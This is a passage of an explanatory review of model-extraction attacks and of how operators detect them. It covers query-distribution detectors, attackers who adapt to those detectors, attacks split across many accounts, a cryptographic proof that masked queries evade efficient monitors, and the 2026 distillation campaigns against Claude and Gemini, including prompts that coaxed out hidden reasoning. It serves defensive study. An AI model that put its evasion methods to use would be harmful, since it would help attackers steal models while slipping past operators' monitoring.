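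Atli and colleagues then considered an attacker without the data constraint. Someone who knows that the victim model identifies birds can collect bird photographs from search engines, research datasets or data vendors, and doesn't need to label them because the victim model does that. If the photographs are similar enough to the victim model's training data, the second classifier does no better than chance. Atli and colleagues concluded that such an attacker would be "virtually undetectable".

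They did not test this by running the detector against an attacker with in-distribution images, and the closest evidence is the detector's failure on varied objects. But the core of the argument doesn't need an experiment, because if extraction queries and honest queries come from the same distribution, any rule based only on the queries will flag both at the same rate. A later proof shows that some extraction escapes every efficient detector of one kind. An experiment could show how closely the attacker's data must match honest users' data to avoid detection.

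Atli and colleagues inferred from this that watermarking and fingerprinting "deserve further study". Neither prevents extraction, but both could expose a surrogate in large-scale use and so make extraction less attractive. They also pointed out a difficulty with DAWN, a watermark that occasionally returns a false answer. A malware scanner cannot do that to its customers, so the operator would have to detect the extraction first and mark only the attacker's answers. But the operator needs a watermark for the attackers it cannot detect, and to use one like DAWN against them, it would have to give occasional false answers to everyone.

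#### Detection from 100 images

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues object that the detector of Atli and colleagues was trained on the same collection the attacker used, which no operator could know in advance. Atli and colleagues had partly addressed this by also testing 20,000 photographs from a different collection, OpenImages, and no rate changed by more than three percentage points. But both collections consist of general photographs, and an attacker might have other kinds of images.

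HODA, the detector that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues built, needs no attack images at all. It relies on how early in training a model settles on its answer:

1. While training the victim, the operator saves copies of it at, say, 11 stages.
2. Each incoming image goes to all 11 copies. Its hardness is the stage from which the predicted label no longer changes. A clear picture of a ship might get the label "ship" from an early stage onwards, while the label of a stranger image keeps changing until late.
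3. The operator keeps a histogram of hardness for each account.
4. After a fixed number of images, the operator compares this histogram with that of ordinary images, using one minus the correlation between them as the distance. The threshold is the largest distance found among 40,000 random sequences of ordinary images.

Most images from the victim's own domain are easy in this sense, but few attack images are. With 100 images from each account, HODA flagged every simulated attacker in four attacks on each of two victim models, and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of honest customers. It did equally well on the collection of 256 kinds of object on which the earlier detector had failed, again against photographs from ImageNet. These attackers had each planned to send 50,000 queries, so HODA flagged them after 0.2% of their queries.

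Much of the improvement probably comes from judging images together. In the last row of the table above, the detector flags 63% of attack images and 44% of honest ones, a difference too small to classify a single image reliably. Over 100 images, we would expect about 63 flags for an attacker and 44 for an honest customer, give or take about five for each. This makes attackers much easier to identify, but only if all 100 images come from the same account.

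HODA narrows the earlier conclusion. To escape detection, an attacker's photographs must resemble the victim's training data in finer ways than just showing some of the same things. But Sadeghzadeh and colleagues still say they deal with "data-limited" attackers, and they simulate honest customers by drawing at random from the victim's test images. If an attacker drew images from the same source, HODA could not distinguish the attacker from an honest customer.

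### Knowledge of the detector

Two groups report that their detectors also catch adaptive attackers, who know that a defence exists and choose queries or training methods accordingly. These results might suggest that the data constraint matters less than Atli and colleagues believed.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave their attacker 1,000 ordinary images to mix with its extraction queries, repeating them when they ran out. HODA still detected nearly all the attacks once it had enough images from the account. The exceptions were Knockoff nets attacks on the ten-class model when nine queries in ten were ordinary, and HODA might have detected these too with more than the 4,000 queries tested. At that ratio, the attacker pays for ten queries to get one useful answer.

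Pal and colleagues make a broader claim for VarDetect, their monitor for image classifiers. They train an encoder to map the victim's training images and noisy versions of them to separate regions, so they need no attack data either. VarDetect uses the MMD to compare the embeddings of a customer's last 100 images with those of the training images. They tested it against two adaptive attackers.

The first attacker spread extraction queries among ordinary ones. When 15% of the queries served extraction, VarDetect detected three types of attack on three victim models, with one exception, which it detected at 25%. At 5%, it missed the attacks on a model that classifies clothing. An attacker who has to stay at 5% needs a million queries to make 50,000 useful ones, which adds a real cost but does not stop anyone who can pay it.

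It is unclear how strict the monitor was, because Pal and colleagues give the alarm threshold for these tests as 0.25 in their main text and 0.5 in an appendix. In another of their experiments, a threshold of 0.25 caused false alarms on two of the three models when honest customers sent related kinds of image that were missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar road signs. Raising the threshold to 0.5 eliminated these false alarms.

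The other attacker had a complete copy of the encoder and altered each image step by step to bring its embedding closer to the ordinary ones. This never worked, with five step sizes and up to 5,000 steps. The result is good, but it covers only one simple method, and Libon and colleagues warn that attackers who tried harder later broke defences in neighbouring fields that had passed similar tests.

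Both studies still limit the attacker's data. Pal and colleagues state that their attacker has little or no access to the victim's training data. In both studies, the queries that teach the surrogate still come from outside the victim's domain, and the ordinary images serve only to hide them. An attacker with 50,000 ordinary images could use those as the extraction queries, and would then have no unusual queries to hide and no need to know that a detector existed.

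An operator can't safely rely on attackers not knowing how its detector works. Researchers publish their detectors, often with the code, and an attacker can learn something from which accounts the operator closes. Keeping the threshold and reference traffic secret may help against an attacker who has to disguise queries that don't resemble normal traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong had an attacker choose less conspicuous Wikipedia text, the surrogate model got worse. Knowing how the detector works is most useful to attackers who lack realistic data, but it doesn't make up for not having that data.

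### Is realistic data hard to get?

Researchers have continued to assume that attackers have limited data. *D-ADD* (2025) describes attackers as typically having little or no access to the victim's training data. *QUEEN* (2024) gives the usual justification, which is that an attacker with plenty of data and computing power could train a model independently and would have no reason to steal one.

An attacker may already have realistic data and need only the labels, which this justification overlooks. A hospital, for example, may have a hundred thousand retina scans but no specialist with time to grade them, so it would take the grades from the victim. With a language model, the gap between the difficulty of getting questions and that of getting good answers is even wider. Public logs contain real people's conversations with chatbots, and most of the queries in the SeqKD attack described earlier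 came from such logs.

However, realistic questions do not always teach a surrogate what the attacker wants. Khilar trained a small surrogate that at first solved only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on answers to 3,000 generated mathematics questions raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, but Khilar's detectors usually caught campaigns made up of such questions. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. Only about 1.5% of ordinary users' questions were useful in this way, so the attacker could not ask mainly about mathematics and still look ordinary.

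The exact percentage deserves little weight because it comes from one small model and a difference of a few dozen answers out of 400. In the same study, models that already had the mathematical skill and only needed to learn how to present an answer gained as much from inconspicuous queries as from conspicuous ones. Khilar also points out that a business could forward its own customers' requests to the victim and keep the answers. It would have no shortage of inconspicuous queries, because they would come from real customers. Khilar considers this case the hardest to detect but did not simulate it.

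The data constraint is therefore most plausible when the attacker wants one specialised skill and has no users who need it, and least plausible for general-purpose models and for attackers with their own customers.

### Query budget and the form of the answers

A limit on queries can leave the attacker with too few answers to train a useful surrogate. It also makes the attack harder to disguise, because cover queries count toward the limit. A detector that stops an attacker imposes such a limit. Pal and colleagues tested this by allowing 100,000 queries but cutting the attacker off when VarDetect raised the alarm. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting surrogate.

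| Victim's task | Unrelated photographs, not stopped | Stopped at the alarm | Altered real images, not stopped | Stopped at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 81.1% | 12.2% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Road signs | 94.0% | 6.7% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| House numbers | 92.6% | 15.7% | 71.1% | 41.4% |

Attackers who used unrelated photographs got surrogates that were little or no better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on clothing and on house numbers. Attackers who altered a limited number of real images did far better, and on clothing they kept about nine tenths of the accuracy. This is probably because the surrogate learned a good deal from the real images before the altered ones exposed the attacker. VarDetect detected both attacks in all three rows, but only the attack that used unrelated photographs failed.

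Data and queries can partly replace each other. Some attackers have no images, so they train a second model to generate them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff nets needs thousands. An attacker without data therefore sends more unusual queries and is exposed to detection for much longer.

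Attackers who target language models are unlikely to face a tight query budget. *DistillGuard* estimates that copying a capability takes a few thousand queries and costs tens of dollars, and its own experiments used 10,000 prompts. Few operators could set a query limit low enough to prevent such copying without also blocking ordinary business customers.

Of the constraints on an attacker, the operator has the most direct control over the form of the answers. Atli and colleagues repeated their attack on victim models that returned only a label instead of all the probabilities. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for 200 species of bird, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for 43 road signs. When there are many classes, the full list of probabilities contains far more information than the top label alone, so withholding it lowers the surrogate's accuracy more.

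This helps detection indirectly. No single query looks more suspicious, but an attacker who learns less from each answer needs more queries, as Tramèr and colleagues found, and so fills more traffic windows.

A language model has to return text, and text is enough to train on. The operator can shorten the answers, but customers get the shortened answers too. When *DistillGuard* removed the reasoning and left only the results, the surrogate's score in mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while the victim's own score, as customers would experience it, fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The surrogate's programming did not get worse, since a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. Even the loss in mathematics helps the operator less than it appears to, because the surrogate ended up worse than before the extraction, and an attacker who noticed this would discard the answers and go back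 to the model they had before training on them.

### Number of accounts

HODA and VarDetect both assume that one account is one user, which researchers have long known is a weak point. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model its users have learned from the answers they receive. In one test, ten users attacked at the same time. After 1,000 queries each, a single user had learned 28% of the model by this measure, three users who shared their answers had learned 51%, and five 69%.

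That monitor could combine users' answers, but later detectors mostly did not. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that extraction detectors did not combine evidence across users, so all were vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts. It adds that a shared record of queries could leak information about what other customers had asked. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) makes the same criticism of defences that track a session, because an attacker can spread queries over accounts that each look harmless.

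Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 queries and divides them equally among 50 accounts. Honest customers send 9,950,000 queries over the same period, making 10 million in all. The operator uses the MMD detector with windows of 1,500 queries.

| How the operator groups the queries | Full windows containing extraction queries | Extraction queries in each |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends all 50,000 | 33 | 1,500 |
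| Fifty accounts, each judged alone | 0 | – |
| All customers pooled | nearly all of 6,666 | 7.5 on average |
| The fifty accounts judged together | 33 | 1,500 |

If the attacker uses a single account, the detector gets 33 windows of pure extraction, and the volume alone might draw attention. If the attacker uses fifty accounts, each sends 1,000 queries and never fills a window. The operator can shorten the windows to 100 queries, so that each account fills ten. Shorter windows would still expose an account that sent only conspicuous queries, but they would be nearly useless if only a tenth of an account's queries served extraction, as tests by Liu, Guo and Dong showed.

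Short windows from single accounts are also hard to judge because one customer's interests are narrower than those of all customers together. An honest student who asks only about chemistry also differs from the average traffic, and a threshold lenient enough not to flag the student will let some attackers through. Each of Khilar's 50 accounts with generated mathematics questions sent only about 33 a week, and monitors that judged accounts separately caught them in at most 1% of weeks.

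Pooling all customers' queries fills the windows but dilutes the extraction to 0.5% of the traffic, a tenth of the lowest share that Liu, Guo and Dong tested. Since detectability depends roughly on *ρ*²*n*, the operator needs windows a hundred times larger to compensate, or 150,000 queries. If half a per cent of honest questions moved to a new subject over that many queries, the detector could mistake the change for extraction.

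Using more accounts does not help against every detector. HODA needs only 100 images from an account, so an attacker with foreign images would have to spread 50,000 queries over more than 500 accounts to stay below that number in each. The classifier of Atli and colleagues judges each query separately, as does the detector in *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting systems that detect intrusions into energy networks. Splitting the queries among thousands of accounts does not affect these two detectors, but they rely entirely on the data constraint, since each query must look foreign by itself.

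It may be fair to assume that a lone researcher or a small firm has few accounts, but not that the best-equipped attackers do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one group of extraction campaigns had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The operator can make accounts more expensive, and Atli and colleagues mention charging every customer in advance for 100,000 queries. The attacker in the example would then pay for five million queries to use 50,000, but the charge would also turn away honest customers who need only a few hundred.

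The operator would do best with the grouping in the last row of the table, which restores all 33 windows of pure extraction. To use it, the operator must already know which fifty accounts belong together.

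## The proof that some extraction cannot be detected

An attacker with plenty of realistic queries does not need to disguise them to escape query detection. Other attackers need queries that customers would not send, and the detectors described so far look for signs of these, such as regular spacing, repetition or an unfamiliar subject. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that query detection cannot protect some models, given an assumption from cryptography. An attacker can choose queries that reveal far more about these models than a customer's would, yet no detector that runs in a reasonable time can tell the two apart.

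### Complete and sound defences

Karchmer studies observational defences, such as PRADA and the MMD detector, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if it lets benign clients use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

Both properties can be put as probabilities. Let *D* be the distribution of ordinary queries.

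- *Completeness.* If a client draws every query independently from *D*, the probability that the defence refuses to serve it is at most *α*.
- *Soundness.* Whatever queries an efficient client chooses, the probability that it avoids refusal and ends up with a surrogate that errs on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs from *D* is at most *β*.

"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This rules out clients that try every possible key to a code.

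Here *α* is a false-positive rate. Soundness is a stronger requirement than a high detection rate because it covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has thought of, and not just the particular attacks researchers tested.

### How a defence could be provably secure

Attackers can need far fewer queries if they choose them. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a model that answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, finding it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random queries, but only ten if each query halves the remaining interval. Those ten queries cluster increasingly close to the threshold, which a detector could notice.

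Learning a threshold is easy even from random inputs. The gap between random inputs and chosen queries seems to be much wider for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and return the answer at the end of the path. Kushilevitz and Mansour published an efficient way to learn trees from chosen queries in 1993. In 2021 nobody knew a polynomial-time way to learn them from uniformly random inputs, and Canetti and Karchmer wrote in *Covert Learning* (2021) that finding one would be a massive breakthrough.

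Karchmer's positive argument builds on this gap:

1. The defence serves a client only as long as its queries teach it no more than random ordinary queries would.
2. Assume that no efficient algorithm can learn the model from random ordinary queries and their answers.
3. A client that extracted the model without being stopped would be such an algorithm, which contradicts the assumption.

The assumption has to hold for typical models of the kind in question, because an operator's model isn't protected by some other model being hard to learn. If it does, a complete and sound defence would be provably secure, which no published detector is.

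However, the assumption in step 2 is strange for most commercial models. The operator usually trained the model on examples, and an attacker with as many ordinary inputs and the victim's answers to them can often train a similar one. The assumption seems more plausible for rules that experts wrote by hand, such as a bank's tests for fraud.

Step 1 also has a problem, and it is the one Karchmer exploits. A defence can only check whether queries look random, and queries that aren't random can pass every efficient test for randomness.

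### Learning parity with noise

A puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise, or LPN, shows how. Someone holds a secret string of bits that we want to discover. We are told the parity of various selections of its bits, which is 1 if the selection contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Some of these parities are wrong, and we don't know which.

Take the secret 101:

| Selected bits | Correct parities | With one error |
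|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| *Solution of the three equations* | *101* | *110* |

Without errors, we can find the secret with school algebra, but a single error makes two of the three bits wrong. For a three-bit secret, we could ask for more parities and test all eight candidates against them, but a 500-bit secret has 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates. Solving for 500 bits takes 500 equations, and if one parity in eight is wrong, the chance that all 500 are correct is about 1 in 10²⁹. Adding equations together to eliminate unknowns makes errors more frequent, because the sum of two such parities is wrong 22% of the time.

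The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recover a long secret from noisy parities or, equivalently, tell the noisy parities from coin flips. Karchmer's theorem needs a stronger, "subexponential" version, in which even about 2^√*n* steps are not enough for a secret of *n* bits. For 10,000 bits, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Cryptographers have long relied on LPN, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

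### Questions that only the attacker can read

Canetti and Karchmer begin with a biologist, Alice, whose laboratory experiments anyone can watch. She wants to learn from them without letting the onlookers learn the same thing. Their solution is covert learning, a method that produces a good model and whose whole record of queries and answers could be faked by someone with only random examples, so well that no efficient observer could tell the fake from the real one.

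The attacker hides each real question by adding a mask to it. Suppose the victim takes four yes-or-no inputs and returns the parity of the first and third. The attacker doesn't know this and wants the answer to 1000, which would show whether the first input matters. Adding two strings here means writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree.

1. The attacker sends three random queries, 0110, 0101 and 1101, and receives the answers 1, 0 and 1.
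2. The attacker secretly selects the first and third of these and adds them, which gives the mask 1011.
3. Adding the real question, 1000, to the mask gives 0011. The attacker then flips each bit with a small probability. Say that only the fourth bit flips, so the query sent is 0010. The victim answers 1.
4. The attacker adds this answer to the answers for the two selected queries: 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. This is the correct answer to 1000.

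The mask cancels because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. The flipped bit did not affect the result because the victim's output does not depend on the fourth input. If the third bit had flipped instead, the result would have been wrong, so the attacker repeats the query with new masks and takes the majority answer.

The operator has seen 0110, 0101, 1101 and 0010. If no bits had been flipped, it could guess the hidden question and find the attacker's selection by solving ordinary equations. The flipped bits turn this into an LPN problem. With only four inputs, anyone could still try every possibility, so the attacker is protected only when there are many inputs. Canetti and Karchmer also turned the masks into an encryption protocol, in which two parties agree on a secret key over a public line.

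Few operators sell a parity function, but many models resemble combinations of them. For example, a small decision tree might return the second input bit if the first is 0, and the third if the first is 1. The second bit, the third bit, and the parity of the first and second each agree with the tree on 75% of inputs. The parity of the first and third agrees on only 25%. If that last function's output is reversed, three of the four functions match the tree on every input, so their majority vote reproduces it.

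An attacker can therefore copy a tree by finding the parities that correlate with it and taking a vote among them. Canetti and Karchmer do this with masked versions of the queries in the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard way to find such parities. The attacker cannot reliably unmask any one answer this time, but the answers together reveal every correlated parity that involves no more than about log *n* of the *n* inputs. Those parities are enough to copy any tree of polynomial size (at most a fixed power of *n*). For such a victim, the attacker can make the surrogate's error as small as desired by sending more queries.

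### The theorem

Karchmer's main result is about models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while also satisfying a basic form of completeness.

The proof uses the defence as a code-breaking tool. If a defence refused 1% of honest clients who send random inputs and half of all clients who send masked queries, anyone could feed it a batch of strings of unknown origin and treat a refusal as evidence that the strings were masked. That would efficiently distinguish noisy parities from coin flips, which the assumption rules out. The defence must therefore refuse masked queries about 1% of the time too, and the remaining attackers extract the model. The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate only by an amount that becomes negligible as *n* grows.

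The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the operator uses and can write all the queries in advance. Complete knowledge of the victim model doesn't help the operator, because Canetti and Karchmer's definition lets the observer choose the model. Replacing PRADA or MMD with a neural network trained to recognise extraction wouldn't help either, since that network is also an efficient algorithm that examines queries. Canetti and Karchmer had already warned in 2021 that covert learning could circumvent query monitors, and they named PRADA as one example.

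An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction* (Karchmer, 2022). The final title adds "efficient" and "observational", and the result depends on both conditions.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers fewer models than the paper's title might suggest. It applies to any program that behaves like a reasonably small decision tree, even if the program is a neural network, but nobody has shown that a typical image classifier behaves like one. The theorem does rule out a defence that is provably sound for all neural networks. Neural networks can imitate decision trees, so such a defence would also be sound for the trees, which is impossible under the assumption.

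The distribution of ordinary queries is a much more serious restriction. The covert attack on trees uses queries that look like coin flips, so it escapes notice only where honest customers' queries look like that too, and real customers' queries do not. A random loan application might describe a seven-year-old with a mortgage and thirty years of employment. A random image is grey static, which the detectors of Atli and colleagues or Sadeghzadeh and colleagues would probably flag at once. An operator whose customers never send such inputs can refuse anyone who does, and the theorem does not show that this defence would fail.

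Karchmer partly relaxed this condition by letting each input have its own probability of being 1, as long as the inputs are independent. This extension works only for models that depend on about log *n* of their inputs, which is roughly ten if there are a thousand. Inputs in real data are far from independent, since age correlates with income and neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

The theorem also assumes that the detector is efficient, which matters for small models. An efficient detector fails once *n* is large enough, but the theorem does not specify how large. In the attack on trees, the secret behind each mask contains on the order of (log₂ *n*)² random bits. For a model with 100 inputs that is about 44 bits, compared with at least 128 for an ordinary encryption key, so an operator might be able to search through the possible secrets.

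A larger model hides the attacker better but makes the attack more expensive. If we ignore logarithmic and constant factors, the number of queries in Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm grows as

*n*^5.83 / 100*τ*²,

where *τ* is the weakest correlation the attacker wants to find. Let *τ* be 0.1, which means looking for parities that agree with the model on at least 55% of inputs.

| Inputs to the model | Randomness in each secret | Queries |
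|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 44 bits | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 2,500 | about 127 bits | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |

At the 50 cents per thousand queries that Google charged in 2016, the first row would cost more than 200 million dollars. The proof for trees requires a much smaller *τ*, and therefore even more queries. These figures are for one algorithm, designed for a proof, and someone may find another that needs fewer queries. With this algorithm, though, the number of queries is polynomial but impractically large, and an operator could stop the attack with a query limit that no real customer would reach. The limit doesn't contradict the theorem, because it would also stop an honest client who sent as many random queries.

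The theorem does not cover accounts, payments or the timing of requests, because masking a query hides its content but not who sent it. Splitting up the queries can also help hide their content. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) divides a learner's queries among *k* servers and limits only what *k* − 1 of them could learn by pooling their records. The method works for any function that combines a small number of parities. With accounts in place of servers, this resembles an attack on an operator that never examines all of the attacker's accounts together.

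The operator could also give false answers to clients it only suspects of extraction. Canetti and Karchmer have a version of covert learning for this case, in which the learner already has some random examples with correct answers. It mixes these in with the masked queries, and because the operator cannot tell them apart, it cannot falsify many answers without the learner noticing. If the learner notices, it stops rather than train a surrogate on bad data, but the operator has still prevented the extraction.

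The theorem is therefore strong evidence against a mathematical guarantee that query monitoring will catch every extraction, but weak evidence about whether it will catch the attackers an operator actually faces. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that reconstruct decision trees and random forests perfectly, with proven bounds on the number of queries, but it doesn't address how to hide the attempt. An attacker in a hurry would probably prefer these algorithms, and monitoring might well detect the attempt.

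### What follows for language models

The proof does not show that anyone can extract a language model undetected, because its masks depend on arithmetic that doesn't work on text. Adding the bits of two questions produces gibberish, which would stand out in any log, and the answer to the gibberish would not be the sum of the two answers. Customers' prompts are also very unlike independent coin flips.

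The positive argument does not reassure the operator either, because it would need a proof, or at least a credible assumption, that nobody can learn a language model's skills from ordinary prompts and the replies to them. The evidence suggests otherwise. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developers transferred its reasoning ability to other models by training them on its written reasoning, without word probabilities. That experiment did not test whether the prompts looked ordinary, but it shows how much an attacker can learn from text alone.

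The same paper describes a 2025 proof by Golowich and colleagues that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn language models with a certain mathematical structure by asking for next-word probabilities. The operator can prevent this by not revealing the probabilities. The proof does not concern hidden queries.

So for language models, the older argument of Atli and colleagues matters more than Karchmer's theorem. If ordinary prompts teach attackers enough, they don't need to disguise their prompts, and the argument needs no cryptographic assumption. Khilar's experiments suggest that ordinary prompts are enough for some skills but fall well short for mathematics. It is an open question whether an attacker could close that gap with prompts that look like ordinary conversation but secretly teach mathematics, and covert learning is a reason to take that question seriously.

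### Does every useful model leak enough to be copied?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues reach a pessimistic conclusion by a different route, which concerns the answers and not the queries. Suppose the operator tries to prevent extraction by giving random wrong answers. If each answer is right more than half the time, an attacker can ask every question repeatedly and take the majority. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, let *ρ* be the highest probability of a wrong answer to any query, and let *q* be the number of queries that would suffice if all answers were right. With *δ* as the allowed probability of failure, the attacker needs at most

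8*q* ln(*q*/*δ*) / (1 − 2*ρ*)²

queries, and the probability of failure at most doubles. The defence multiplies the attacker's costs by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of *q*. An operator who raises *ρ* to one half makes extraction impossible, but only by selling coin flips.

The factor can still be large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries to extract a simple classifier with 64 inputs and a flat boundary between its classes. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per query, this cost 9 cents. If the operator falsified 40% of the answers, the formula would allow about 1.8 million queries for *δ* = 0.05. A more efficient algorithm needed only 36,546, which cost $3.65, so falsifying the answers would add only $3.56 to the thief's costs.

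Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a subtler defence, which answers each query with a slightly different, randomly drawn model so that errors concentrate on difficult cases. This defeated the best algorithms that choose their own queries, but simpler algorithms that learn from random queries still worked. They concluded that there is "no free lunch" and that preventing extraction might require sacrificing accuracy. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), makes the stronger claim that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables extraction.

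That conclusion is broader than the proof supports. The formula starts from *q*, so it applies only if someone already has a method for extracting the model from correct answers. It also assumes that the operator makes a fresh random error each time. An operator could defeat the majority vote by storing its answers and repeating the same false one, though an attacker might avoid this by asking slightly different questions.

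More importantly for detection, the attacker makes no attempt to hide. Sending the same query dozens of times produces the repetition that SEAT counts, and an operator could close the account long before the vote was complete. The inevitability argument shows that useful answers contain what an attacker needs, but the attacker still has to collect it. For the models and query distributions in Karchmer's theorem, the attacker can do so without producing a pattern that an efficient detector could recognise. For other cases, including language models, nobody has proved either that the attacker can always hide or that the operator can always detect the extraction.

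## Detecting accounts that work together

An operator has the text of an account's queries, and also records of who paid for the account, where its requests came from and when they arrived. These records can show that fifty accounts are connected even if the questions from each look ordinary. Companies relied heavily on this information to expose the campaigns against language models that they disclosed in 2026.

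### What an operator knows besides the text

Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, since a whole university may use one. An address also shows roughly where a customer is and whether the requests come from a home or a rented server. Attackers can disguise both their payments and their addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts working for the Chinese company Alibaba. They paid with virtual cards, registered with disposable email addresses and sent their requests through residential proxies, which are ordinary household connections.

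Timing is harder to disguise. An attacker with many accounts will usually have a program divide one long list of questions among them so that no account exceeds its limit. Each account's volume then looks modest, but the accounts tend to start, pause and stop together, which unrelated customers rarely do.

A request also carries metadata, such as an account identifier and the name and version of the program that sent it. A setting that someone forgot to change can connect an anonymous account to an employer. Some intermediaries remove this metadata automatically, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026).

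The agencies also advise companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription plan. Most subscribers use well under their allowance, and new ones take time to find uses for the model. An account that uses its full allowance on the first day is therefore suspicious, as is a personal subscription with the throughput of a large firm.

Finally, other companies may have seen the same attacker. If an attacker divides the work among several providers, each sees only part of it, so a payment card or server that looks harmless to one provider may already have been flagged by another.

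### How weak signals add up

None of this evidence proves much about a single account. Suppose 100 of an operator's 100,000 accounts are used for extraction, and 30% of those reach their maximum use on the first day, compared with 10% of honest accounts. Closing every account that does so would stop 30 extraction accounts and cut off 9,990 honest ones.

Suppose payment records connect fifty accounts, and fifteen of them reached the maximum on the first day. Among fifty unrelated honest accounts, we would expect five to do so, and the chance of fifteen or more is below one in 10,000. Among fifty extraction accounts, we would expect fifteen. Reaching the maximum on the first day is therefore strong evidence about the group, even though it is nearly useless for judging a single account.

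The links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a server with a third, the operator can examine all three together. Pooling their queries fills the traffic windows that each account alone would leave nearly empty, and may reveal repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

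The calculation above assumes that honest accounts in a group behave independently, but they often don't. A firm that buys fifty subscriptions for its programmers will pay with one card, and the programmers will share an address, keep the same hours and perhaps all use the model heavily from the first day. Chains can also link unrelated customers, because a reseller's server connects everyone who buys access through it. Linking accounts shows that they have a common owner or supplier, but not what anyone does with the answers.

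### The disclosures of February 2026

Three American companies described extraction campaigns within two weeks. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory behind the R1 model. The News reported that OpenAI had observed people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees to develop ways of reaching OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

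On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers told it to write its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to collect full reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. The wording of the prompts may have been enough to identify the campaign, since attackers who want hidden reasoning have to ask for it in ways that customers seldom do.

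Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February, when it accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories could not have opened accounts in their own names.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What connected the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
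| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

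DeepSeek's traffic showed the regular patterns produced by dividing work among accounts. Moonshot was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. In both cases, metadata pointed to particular people. That looks like carelessness, and a provider can't count on the next attacker to be as careless.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Although Anthropic found the campaign early, MiniMax still collected more than three times as many exchanges as the other two laboratories together.

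The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 of the 16 million exchanges each. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector did well on windows of 1,500 queries, so the average account would not have filled even one. Some accounts surely sent far more than others, but the low average explains why Anthropic built tools to detect coordination as well as classifiers for the requests.

#### Proxy networks

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. Anthropic calls these networks of accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers.

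Mixing extraction requests with other customers' requests dilutes the extraction within each account, which makes it harder to detect from the text. The operator also learns less by linking accounts, because shared cards and servers may reveal the whole network but not which requests came from a laboratory and which from a student who wanted cheap access. If the resale itself breaks the rules, the operator can close every account without knowing who sent which requests, but it needs more evidence to accuse a particular laboratory.

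### What had changed by September

Anthropic's September report covers further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including all three that it had named in February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
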